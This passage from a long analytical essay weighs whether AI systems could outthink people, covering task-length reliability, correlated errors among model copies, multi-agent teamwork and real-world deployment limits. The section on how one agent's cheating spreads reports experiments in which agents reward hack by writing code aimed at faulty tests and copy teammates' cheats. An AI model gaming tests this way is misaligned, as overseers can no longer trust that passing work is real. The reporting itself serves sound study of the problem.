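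People did better on METR's longer tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which a constant failure rate would reduce to 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but his rule of squaring the success rate each time the task length doubles gives the lower figure.) Their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the figures might combine people of very different ability.

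Later models have also departed from the rule, as their 80% horizons show. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's figures for GPT-5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates, from before the revision to about 12 hours.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon on Ord's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
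| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.6 could do some tasks that take a person two working days, yet it failed a fifth of the time on tasks that take a person an hour. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time, because measuring one would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. Using existing data, Ord's rule puts Claude Opus 4.6's 99% horizon at about 13 minutes, while extending METR's curve puts it at about nine seconds.

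Ramez Naam, who argued against Good's intelligence explosion, thinks horizons on real work are much shorter still. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At 80% success, the horizons he extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR warns that its tasks are much tidier than most jobs.

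### Whether a machine gets worse as it goes on

If an agent's failure rate changes during a task, it might fall as the agent settles in or rise in something like the way a person's does. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes an analysis by Hamilton that allowed for either. It assumes that the success rate on a task of length *t* is

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ),

where *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1 and rises if it is above. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

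Zhao proved that the horizon data cannot establish this, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have one of 10 hours. An agent with a constant failure rate on each kind would complete 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. The success rate drops so little in the second hour because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks in the first. METR's results for GPT-5 show that tasks do differ in this way. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

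Zhao then tested directly whether the same steps get harder when they are part of a longer task. The models did chains of simple arithmetic. They started with a number, multiplied it by one given figure and added another, then did the same to the result with the next pair of figures. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, 100 chains of 24 steps, plus versions that began with the same 24 steps and continued to 48. The model attempted each version eight times.

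In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued, even though the steps were identical. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31 percentage points when the task was extended to 96 steps.

Much of the decline came from the longer prompt. In one experiment, Zhao separated the effect of prompt length from that of the number of steps requested by giving the model figures for 48 steps but asking for only the first 24 results. The longer lists added just 144 tokens but lowered the success rate by 11.5 points, while asking for more steps lowered it by only about one. On the second model, the longer lists accounted for about half of the decline.

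Qwen3-8B also got worse within a single run. If its failure rate had stayed constant, it would have completed all 48 steps about 50 percentage points more often than it did. This decline resembles fatigue, though it isn't caused by hardware wear. It should also be easier to fix than human fatigue, because an operator can start a new copy with a short text containing only the latest result. These were small models doing artificial sums, so the size of the effect may be very different in the best models. But the experiments show that a system can do worse as its task gets longer even though its processors don't tire.

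### Weeks of programming

The longest tests of endurance are in programming. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, models work alone for weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Bogaart and colleagues reported in early July 2026 that the best model scored 56%. A model could not score that high if it stopped making progress after the first hundred steps. A constant 1% chance of a fatal error at each step would make such a score practically impossible, so the models must make far fewer errors or correct most of them.

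MirrorCode suits machines in one respect, because the original program defines what the copy should do. Someone designing a new program must also decide what it should do, and may learn only months later that they chose wrong.

A person who plays the same game for a week gets tired but usually also gets better at it. Machines may lack this ability to improve with long practice. Another Epoch AI benchmark, EBR-bench, tests whether models learn from their mistakes when they play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly. By July 2026 there was little evidence that they did.

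### Random and systematic errors

Asking again can correct an error only if the model does not make it every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often this is the case. Several of them worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

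Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. If a model chooses the same wrong answer all 30 times, its error is all bias, while if it chooses a different answer almost every time, most of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues tested models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI ought to behave. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025.

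In every setting, errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions need more reasoning, which could partly explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but a larger share of their error was variance.

Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall, but they were not always more consistent. The share of their errors that was random fell on easy questions and stayed the same or grew on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models got larger, their ability to identify the right destination improved faster than their ability to stay on a long path.

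This supports the God in a box scenario more than the paper's title suggests, because repetition can remove random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. A person can't easily use this method alone because they would remember their earlier answers, whereas a fresh copy of a model starts without that memory. But averaging works only for questions an operator can ask again, and many actions cannot be undone.

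### Forty-nine physics problems out of fifty

The best evidence that machines can be more accurate than experts comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists. A world expert could typically do one in about a day or less, but physicists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. One problem required adapting equations from a five-dimensional model of a black hole to four dimensions and then solving them by computer. It took one of the physicists who wrote the original paper about a day.

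GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web access, got 49 of the 50 right for less than $3 each on average. Without web access it got 46. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 either way, while the open model GLM 5.3 got only 21 with web access. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once, so another run might give slightly different scores.

GPT-6 Astra had at first appeared to do worse. Chandra and colleagues checked several of its answers that differed from the experts' solutions and found subtle errors in the solutions. Once the experts corrected these errors, the model's answer proved right in each case. Even three such mistakes would give the experts an error rate of 6%, compared with 2% for the model. The experts' true rate could be higher, because nobody had the same reason to recheck the solutions that matched the model's answers.

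The only problem that no agent solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. To solve it, an agent had to read the wording loosely, as a researcher with slightly imprecise data might have to. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra also wrongly judged two solvable problems impossible.

Other models made mistakes that an expert would have noticed at once. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional black-hole formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. GLM 5.3 also got a sign wrong early in a set of linked problems, and the mistake carried through the rest, as the arithmetic of accumulating error predicts when nobody checks the early steps.

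All 50 problems had definite answers, and none required much originality. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist must also choose a worthwhile question and turn it into a calculation. In their experience, agents are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. Even with a 98% success rate, a project that needed 50 such calculations would get all of them right only 36% of the time if nobody checked any.

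### Human and machine errors compared

The best machines now seem to make fewer errors than experts on well-defined calculations, but they compare less well where judgment matters. Newsroom America reported that in METR's November tests, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such work has no answer key, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in taste, but a machine meant to outthink everyone would have to do this kind of work too.

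People and models also make errors for different reasons. People miss things when they are bored or short of sleep, which an employer can predict from the time of day. A model's reliability doesn't depend on the time of day, but it can fall as the text gets longer, and it can vary widely between tasks that look equally hard to a person. In METR's results, for example, GPT-5 never completed a third of the tasks, and more attempts at those would probably not have helped.

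Random errors are the easiest to detect, because an operator can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Only an outside check, such as a computer, an experiment or a person who knows the subject, can reveal a systematic error, because a model that misreads a question the same way every time will give consistent answers. Cheating is harder to catch because the result may pass the test, so METR has several people review suspicious runs.

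Premise 3 is therefore true of processors but only partly true of the agents that run on them. An agent can work for weeks if a person or program keeps its working text manageable and catches its mistakes before they spread. Premise 4 holds for well-defined problems that take an expert about a day, and for longer ones where a computer can check the result. Nobody has shown that it holds for long projects without such checks.

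Most questions have no checker like Lean, so the operator of a God in a box might have thousands of copies check one another's work. That would help only if the copies did not all make the same mistakes.

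## Experiments on many copies working together

Copies of a language model run from the same file of numbers, so they have the same training and the same stored knowledge. Each copy works from its own text, which contains its instructions, its other input and its output so far. It cannot use another copy's text unless a person or program passes it on. Two copies can also answer the same question differently, because most systems choose each token partly at random. If the 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on Navier–Stokes all ran from one file, they had the same training but had to send messages to share their work.

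### The case for copying

Three of the machine advantages on Bostrom's list, which AI Impacts reprints, come from copying. An operator can copy software almost instantly to fill the available hardware, while people reproduce slowly and every child starts without its parents' knowledge. Bostrom also expected a "copy clan", a group of identical programs with a shared goal, to avoid the effort that human organisations waste because their members want different things. Finally, a billion copies might synchronise their databases every hour, so that each knew everything the others had just learned.

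Operators can already copy models this quickly, but pooling memories is harder. Changing a model's file takes further training, so copies at work mostly share what they learn by writing notes. A million copies each writing 100 words an hour would produce 100 million words every hour, which would take a person three and a half working years to read. Models read much faster than people, but current ones can't hold that much text at once, so someone would have to decide which notes each copy should see.

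### How many copies there could be

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the possible number of copies in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined that around 2036 a company trains an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. The calculation has three steps:

1. Training the AI takes 10³⁰ operations.
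2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second.
3. The computers that trained it can therefore run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The number is so large because training a model takes far more computation than running a copy of it. Karnofsky adapted both inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, and either could be off by a large factor.

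More recent figures follow from Epoch AI's estimate of how much text 40% of the world's AI computing power could have produced with Kimi K2.6 at the end of 2025. A copy writing non-stop at 35 tokens a second produces about 92 million tokens a month, so those chips could have run between 14 million and 630 million copies at once. A very large data centre, with a tenth of that capacity, could have run between 1.4 million and 63 million.

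Kimi K2.6 can't do every remote job, and a model that could might need more computation per token. Still, a single company could plausibly run as many copies as a country has workers. What the copies could achieve depends on how much their work overlaps.

### Why a million copies can count as two

Suppose a hospital asks *n* copies to estimate the right dose of a drug, and takes the average. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation *r*. The variance of the average is then

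σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent judges would have variance σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

So *n* correlated judges are worth *m* independent ones. If *r* is 0.5, a million copies are worth 1,000,000 / 500,000.5, or almost exactly two, independent judges. However many copies the hospital adds, *m* can never exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 copies | Worth of 1,000 copies | Worth of a million copies |
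|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small group, makes a million copies equivalent to only about a hundred independent ones. The formula comes from survey statistics, where a pollster learns less from ten members of one family than from ten strangers.

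### How alike the errors are

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, measured the correlation between answers from the same model. They asked three small models to solve school arithmetic problems 32 times each. The correlations were between about 0.45 and 0.6, which made the 32 answers worth only 1.7 to 2.1 independent ones. One model was right 79% of the time on a single attempt and 82% by majority vote over its 32 answers. If the answers had been independent, the majority would almost always have been right.

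The copies in this experiment never communicated. Their results correlated because the model nearly always solved some problems and nearly always failed others. When Yu and colleagues worded the instructions differently for each copy, the correlation usually fell, but only by 16% on average.

Averaging numerical estimates helps little more than voting. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that visitors to a fair had made widely scattered guesses at an ox's weight, but their median was within 0.8% of the truth. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked teams of up to 30 copies of a model to make rough estimates of quantities. About 87% of the squared error came from mistakes that all copies of a model shared, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. The copies tended to be wrong in the same direction, unlike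 Galton's visitors, who guessed too high or too low for different reasons.

An operator could use models from several companies instead, but their errors are also alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, they may therefore become less useful as checks on one another.

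In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. The majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

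Later studies found much the same. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, which made 21 judges worth about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on questions like Kohli's and again found them worth about two votes. The models reproduced the spread of human opinion on each question as well as 2.3 to 3.8 human answers did, and their errors were as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 human answers. The number depends on the measure, but it was far below 32 on every one.

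Most of these experiments used small models or short questions with a fixed set of answers. Correlations could be lower on long, open-ended problems that allow many approaches. But they would have to be tiny for a million opinions to be worth even a thousand independent ones.

### When one good answer is enough

The formula applies to groups that combine their answers to the same question. An operator who can recognise a correct answer needs only one copy to find it. On school arithmetic, Fortuna and Bertalanič's models were right 34% of the time on average, but there was a 54% chance that at least one of 30 copies would be right. Voting captured almost none of this gain because the copies with the right answer were often in the minority.

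This is why copies are so useful in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. But if a proof needs an idea that the model would never produce, every copy will fail.

### Dividing the work

The formula also doesn't apply when copies do different parts of a job. A builder and an electrician can do better together than either would alone, even if they agree about everything.

Whether teams of agents gain from dividing the work depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task. Each team had roughly the same total computation as the single agent.

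| Task | Single agent's score | Teams' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | Up to 63% |
| Searching the web | 32% | Up to 35% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44–51% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17–35% |

Across all tasks and teams, the average change was almost exactly zero. In the financial tasks, one agent could study the news about a merger while another read official filings and a third looked at the company's operations. In Minecraft, an agent had to make objects from raw materials in a fixed order. A single agent could build a stone wall by looking up the recipe, arranging the stones and crafting the wall. A team split these steps among three agents, although only the crafting needed to be done separately. Their messages used up computation that the single agent spent on the task.

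These teams did worse than a single agent. Amdahl's law alone could explain why teams gained nothing in Minecraft, but it can't explain why these did worse. Each agent also knew only what the others had told it about their work, while the single agent could refer back to everything it had done. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may waste less effort on messages.

Teams do better when extra agents bring extra computation. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave copies of GPT-5.6 Sol six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. A single agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 agents, eight times as many, reached only 55%. The largest team had 6,144 agent-hours, about three working years, so its advantage over one agent with six hours is less impressive than it first appears.

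The agents organised themselves without a manager. They had almost identical instructions and could claim tasks, send messages and add their work to a shared set of files. In the team of 128, agents began to choose reviewers with relevant experience. In the team of 1,024, several specialised in combining other agents' work, and when one failed, another with the same speciality could take over. Copies that start out the same can therefore divide labour in something like the way people do.

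Communication still becomes a problem as teams grow. If everyone has to read everyone else's messages, ten agents have 90 one-way connections and a thousand have 999,000. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that as agents were added, token use grew with the square of their number, and performance typically rose and then fell. On logic questions, going from one agent to eight lowered one model's accuracy by about 27%. Psychologists have observed a similar decline in people, called the Ringelmann effect, in which each member of a team pulling a rope pulls less hard as the team grows. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič offer a way to estimate from a small trial whether more agents will still add independent evidence. They also report that only teams of different models escaped a fixed ceiling.

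### How one agent's cheating spreads

Agents that read each other's work can also pick up each other's faults. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. The agents had to write short programs, but one test for each program required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if a task was impossible.

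Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of those who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents ran the same model in both cases, so testing one copy alone would have been very misleading about how the team behaved.

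An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. One reason may be that the record showed them how. Every honest program failed the faulty test, so the cheat was the only example of a program that passed. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but one warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. When the record listed a cheat as accepted, however, most agents cheated despite a warning.

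Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. So besides sharing errors from training, copies can pass new errors to each other and become still more alike.

These results have important limits. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them used programming tasks that agents could not pass without cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and after seeing an accepted cheat it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The habit of cheating also faded when an operator started a new agent. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on its next problem 70% of the time, but a new agent given only the first one's notes did so 39% of the time, not much above the 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. An operator can restart a copy whenever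 its habits become a problem, which an employer can't do with a person.

### What people gain from being different

Vinge (2005) said in a talk that humanity as a whole was "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". He offered this as a reason to give technology that extends human intelligence to as many people as possible, and did not try to measure that wisdom. Part of it comes from people's different experiences. For example, a farmer knows which field floods and a nurse knows which patient has stopped eating, and neither fact is in any model's training data.

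People who have lived different lives also make different mistakes. On the questions about pairs of sentences, Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the nine models. This estimate probably favors people somewhat, because Kohli simulated each panel by drawing answers at random from a pool, which removes any tendency for the same two people to make the same mistakes. The majority of human answers also defined which answer was correct.

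Human institutions also use disagreement. A court hears two opposing lawyers, and a scientist can build a career on showing that a rival was wrong. Operators can copy some of these arrangements. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated that errors multiplied about 17 times in teams whose members worked separately, but only about four times in teams with a coordinator who checked their work. A coordinator running from the same file will still miss the errors it would have made itself.

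However, human variety depends on specialists, who take decades to train, often misunderstand each other and can't hand over what they know by copying a file. A single copy of a leading model has been trained on more legal text than most doctors have read and more medical text than most lawyers have, so it may not need a colleague to answer a question that involves both fields. People also copy each other's mistakes. Humanity's advantage is greatest on questions that depend on local knowledge or on noticing a mistake that everyone with the same training would make.

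### One mind or many?

Bostrom's idea of a copy clan suggests that identical copies with one goal are in effect a single mind. They would have no conflicting interests and would hold roughly the same opinions. On this view, a data centre running a million copies could fairly be called one machine that thinks about a million things at once.

Other writers expect many separate minds rather than one, largely because of how companies build and use AI. Hardware limits how big a single model can be, but the computers that trained it can run thousands of copies. Developers mostly train each agent to succeed at its own task, not to treat another copy's task as its own. When agents work together, one usually directs the others. Copies also receive each other's thoughts as text that anyone could have written, so an outsider might deceive one by posing as another copy.

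The experiments fit the second description better. The agents that rebuilt pandoc had to negotiate over who would do what, and Vaid's agents ran from the same file but behaved very differently depending on what they had seen. Copies with the same goal don't automatically know the same things, but developers could train future copies to cooperate more closely.

If closer cooperation gave the copies more similar beliefs and habits, they would find it easier to divide a job but be less likely to catch each other's errors. An operator could keep their goal the same while giving them different training or long separate experience, though they would then no longer be identical copies.

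## What happens when capable systems are put to work

Even if a data centre full of copies shared their work well and caught one another's errors, they would still produce only text and instructions. People would have to supply facts, run tests, pay for construction and give permission before those ideas could cure a disease or shorten a railway journey. Capability is what a system can do under test, and deployment is its use in the world with particular access, permissions and costs. Many critics of the God in a box scenario object that deployment limits what a machine can achieve, however well it thinks. The obstacles they have in mind range from the growth rate of cells to the caution of regulators, and some would be much easier to remove than others.

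### When more intelligence stops helping

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to transform the world, but he also gives one of the fullest lists of obstacles. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do any work a person can do remotely. Millions of copies would run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

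He doubts that it would transform the world within days, and equally doubts that it would add very little. His argument uses the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output from increasing one ingredient while the others stay fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei lists five things that could similarly hold back a project with plenty of intelligence:

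- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments must follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments are hard to change.
- **Physical laws.** Erasing a bit of information, for example, takes a minimum amount of energy.

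How much a shortage matters depends on whether intelligence can make up for it. Suppose a project depends equally on intelligence, I, and on other resources, R, such as laboratories and permits. A standard formula from economics gives its output as

Y = (½ × I^ρ + ½ × R^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. The table shows what happens if intelligence increases 10,000 times and the other resources stay the same.

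| How well intelligence replaces other resources | ρ | Increase in output | Highest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| Somewhat better | −0.25 | 11 times | 16 times |
| Fairly well | 0 | 100 times | No limit |
| Very well | 0.5 | 2,550 times | No limit |

At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the square root of I × R. The top row gives the same result as Amdahl's law when half of the work cannot be sped up. Nobody knows the right value of ρ for science in general, and it may change. Amodei expects other shortages to greatly limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but less so over time, because clever researchers find ways around them. They might learn to test a drug on cell cultures instead of live animals, or design a better accelerator.

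### Experiments and construction

According to Amodei, biologists can wait days or weeks for cells to grow and months for animal experiments, and studies of people often take years. Even so, he thinks a country of geniuses could speed up the most important discoveries in biology at least tenfold. These discoveries, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR, open up new ways to measure or alter living things. He estimates that there is about one a year and that together they account for more than half of the field's progress.

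He gives several reasons to think these discoveries depend more on ingenuity than on waiting. A small number of researchers make most of them, often more than one each, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many are independent, so different teams could pursue them at the same time. Some also came later than necessary. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

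The 25-year CRISPR delay is good evidence that ideas were scarce, but better thinking would probably have saved less time than that. Biologists spent some of those years doing experiments to find out how the bacterial system worked. A machine in the 1980s would also have had to choose this neglected idea, without hindsight, from many others that looked just as promising.

Construction takes time too. Milton Mueller, a specialist in internet governance, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) that superior intelligence does not bring unlimited physical power. The article criticizes the whole idea of general machine intelligence, and on this point he is clearly right, since a design for a power station generates no electricity until somebody builds the station. This rules out an all-powerful machine, but the "God in a box" scenario only requires a machine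 that thinks better than people.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A machine may also lack the facts it needs. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places and exists only in scattered pieces. One example is a farmer's knowledge of which field floods.

The machine could question employees, but they would answer at human speed. If it needed to talk to each of 1,000 employees for an hour, that would take 1,000 hours of their working time, however fast the machine thought. Some would forget to mention important information, and others might have reasons to hide it.

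Most tests of AI avoid this problem by supplying the relevant facts. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests based on valuable digital work and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. They concluded that high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions. By contrast, Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work require models to gather context themselves. Hong and colleagues report that the two leading models met an average of 65% of the requirements on tasks such as graphic design and planning research. When Epoch AI's Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

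### The cost of checking

Mathematicians can check a proof by computer, but checking most other work takes an expert's time. Once checking is the bottleneck, a machine that thinks faster is no more useful unless it also thinks better. Suppose five engineers can each check eight of a machine's designs a day, and one design in ten is good. They will find four good designs a day whether the machine produces a hundred or a million. If nine in ten are good, they will find 36.

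If people trusted the machine, they could check just a sample of its answers, but they would first need evidence that it deserved their trust. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its answers are wrong, they would have to check about 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. They would need to repeat this for each new kind of work, since a good record in bridge design is little evidence that the machine gives good tax advice.

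The gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones may be growing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it a "growing chasm" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Their testing project, CRUX, tested leading agents on open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The review showed that the agents lacked the capability to produce usable papers.

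### Slow adoption, and the difference between capability and power

Even a reliable system takes time to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. The legal review site Jotwell illustrates this with law firms. Someone develops a better language model, someone else turns it into a legal research tool, and then someone has to persuade firms to use it. A benchmark measures the model but shows little about product development or adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which does not mean its effects will be small.

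*AI as Normal Technology* argues that superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, is an incoherent idea. It distinguishes capability from power and attributes human power to tools rather than raw intelligence. A modern surveyor with a satellite receiver can map a valley better than the cleverest person of the Stone Age, although their brains are much the same. If AI is another such tool, better AI makes the people who control it more powerful.

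This distinction is useful, but the idea of a machine that outthinks people is still coherent. The surveyor's receiver does only part of the work, whereas an AI might also choose what to map and work out what the map means. Narayanan and Kapoor make one prediction that bears directly on thinking, which is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The professionals' tie with the best bots on Metaculus in summer 2026 is consistent with that so far. The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that adoption is slow where safety matters, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change human life.

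Radiology is a common example of slow replacement. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon surpass them, a prediction he has since withdrawn. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. But the hospital may be examining more patients, and its hiring does not show whether a radiologist or a model reads a given scan better.

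By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were calling advanced AI transformative and expecting its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace more than capability will, but they disagree with people who use bottlenecks to end the argument. When someone says AI won't cure diseases quickly because clinical trials take years, Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether trials could be faster, for example by replacing some with computer simulations. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study questions like this.

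### Restrictions on use

Governments and developers sometimes withhold a system that already works. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that on June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions didn't make the three models less capable, but they kept most people from using them for a time.

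Other restrictions respond to real faults. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it covers a large number of miles. California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways on November 11, after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

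Waymo's cars can have a low crash rate and still behave badly at road closures, because closures make up very little of anyone's driving. Most people know what a police car across the road means even if they have never encountered one there, so the regulator was responding partly to a gap in the cars' capability. The state can suspend the licence of a person who drives into a closure, but a fault in Waymo's software may affect every car that runs it. A week after the ban, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

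### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of AI on paid work, removes several of these obstacles and shows how much difficulty remains. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and had cost about $144,000 in total. Each AI agent received the client's brief and all the files it needed. Three people compared its work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which most of them judged the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

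When the test began in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About 46% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files, and some had more than one of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, the same house looked different from one picture to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image making, writing and simple web graphics.

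| Results published | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By early July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the two middle figures, and Anthropic published the last one in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In Anthropic's table, two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

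The rise came from better software as well as better models. The Center for AI Safety had improved the software around the models for the July tests, according to its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026), in *AI打工大排行*, explains that a second agent now inspected each piece of work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. If it had always spent that much, each acceptable result would have cost about $930, more than the $633 average cost of a freelancer's project.

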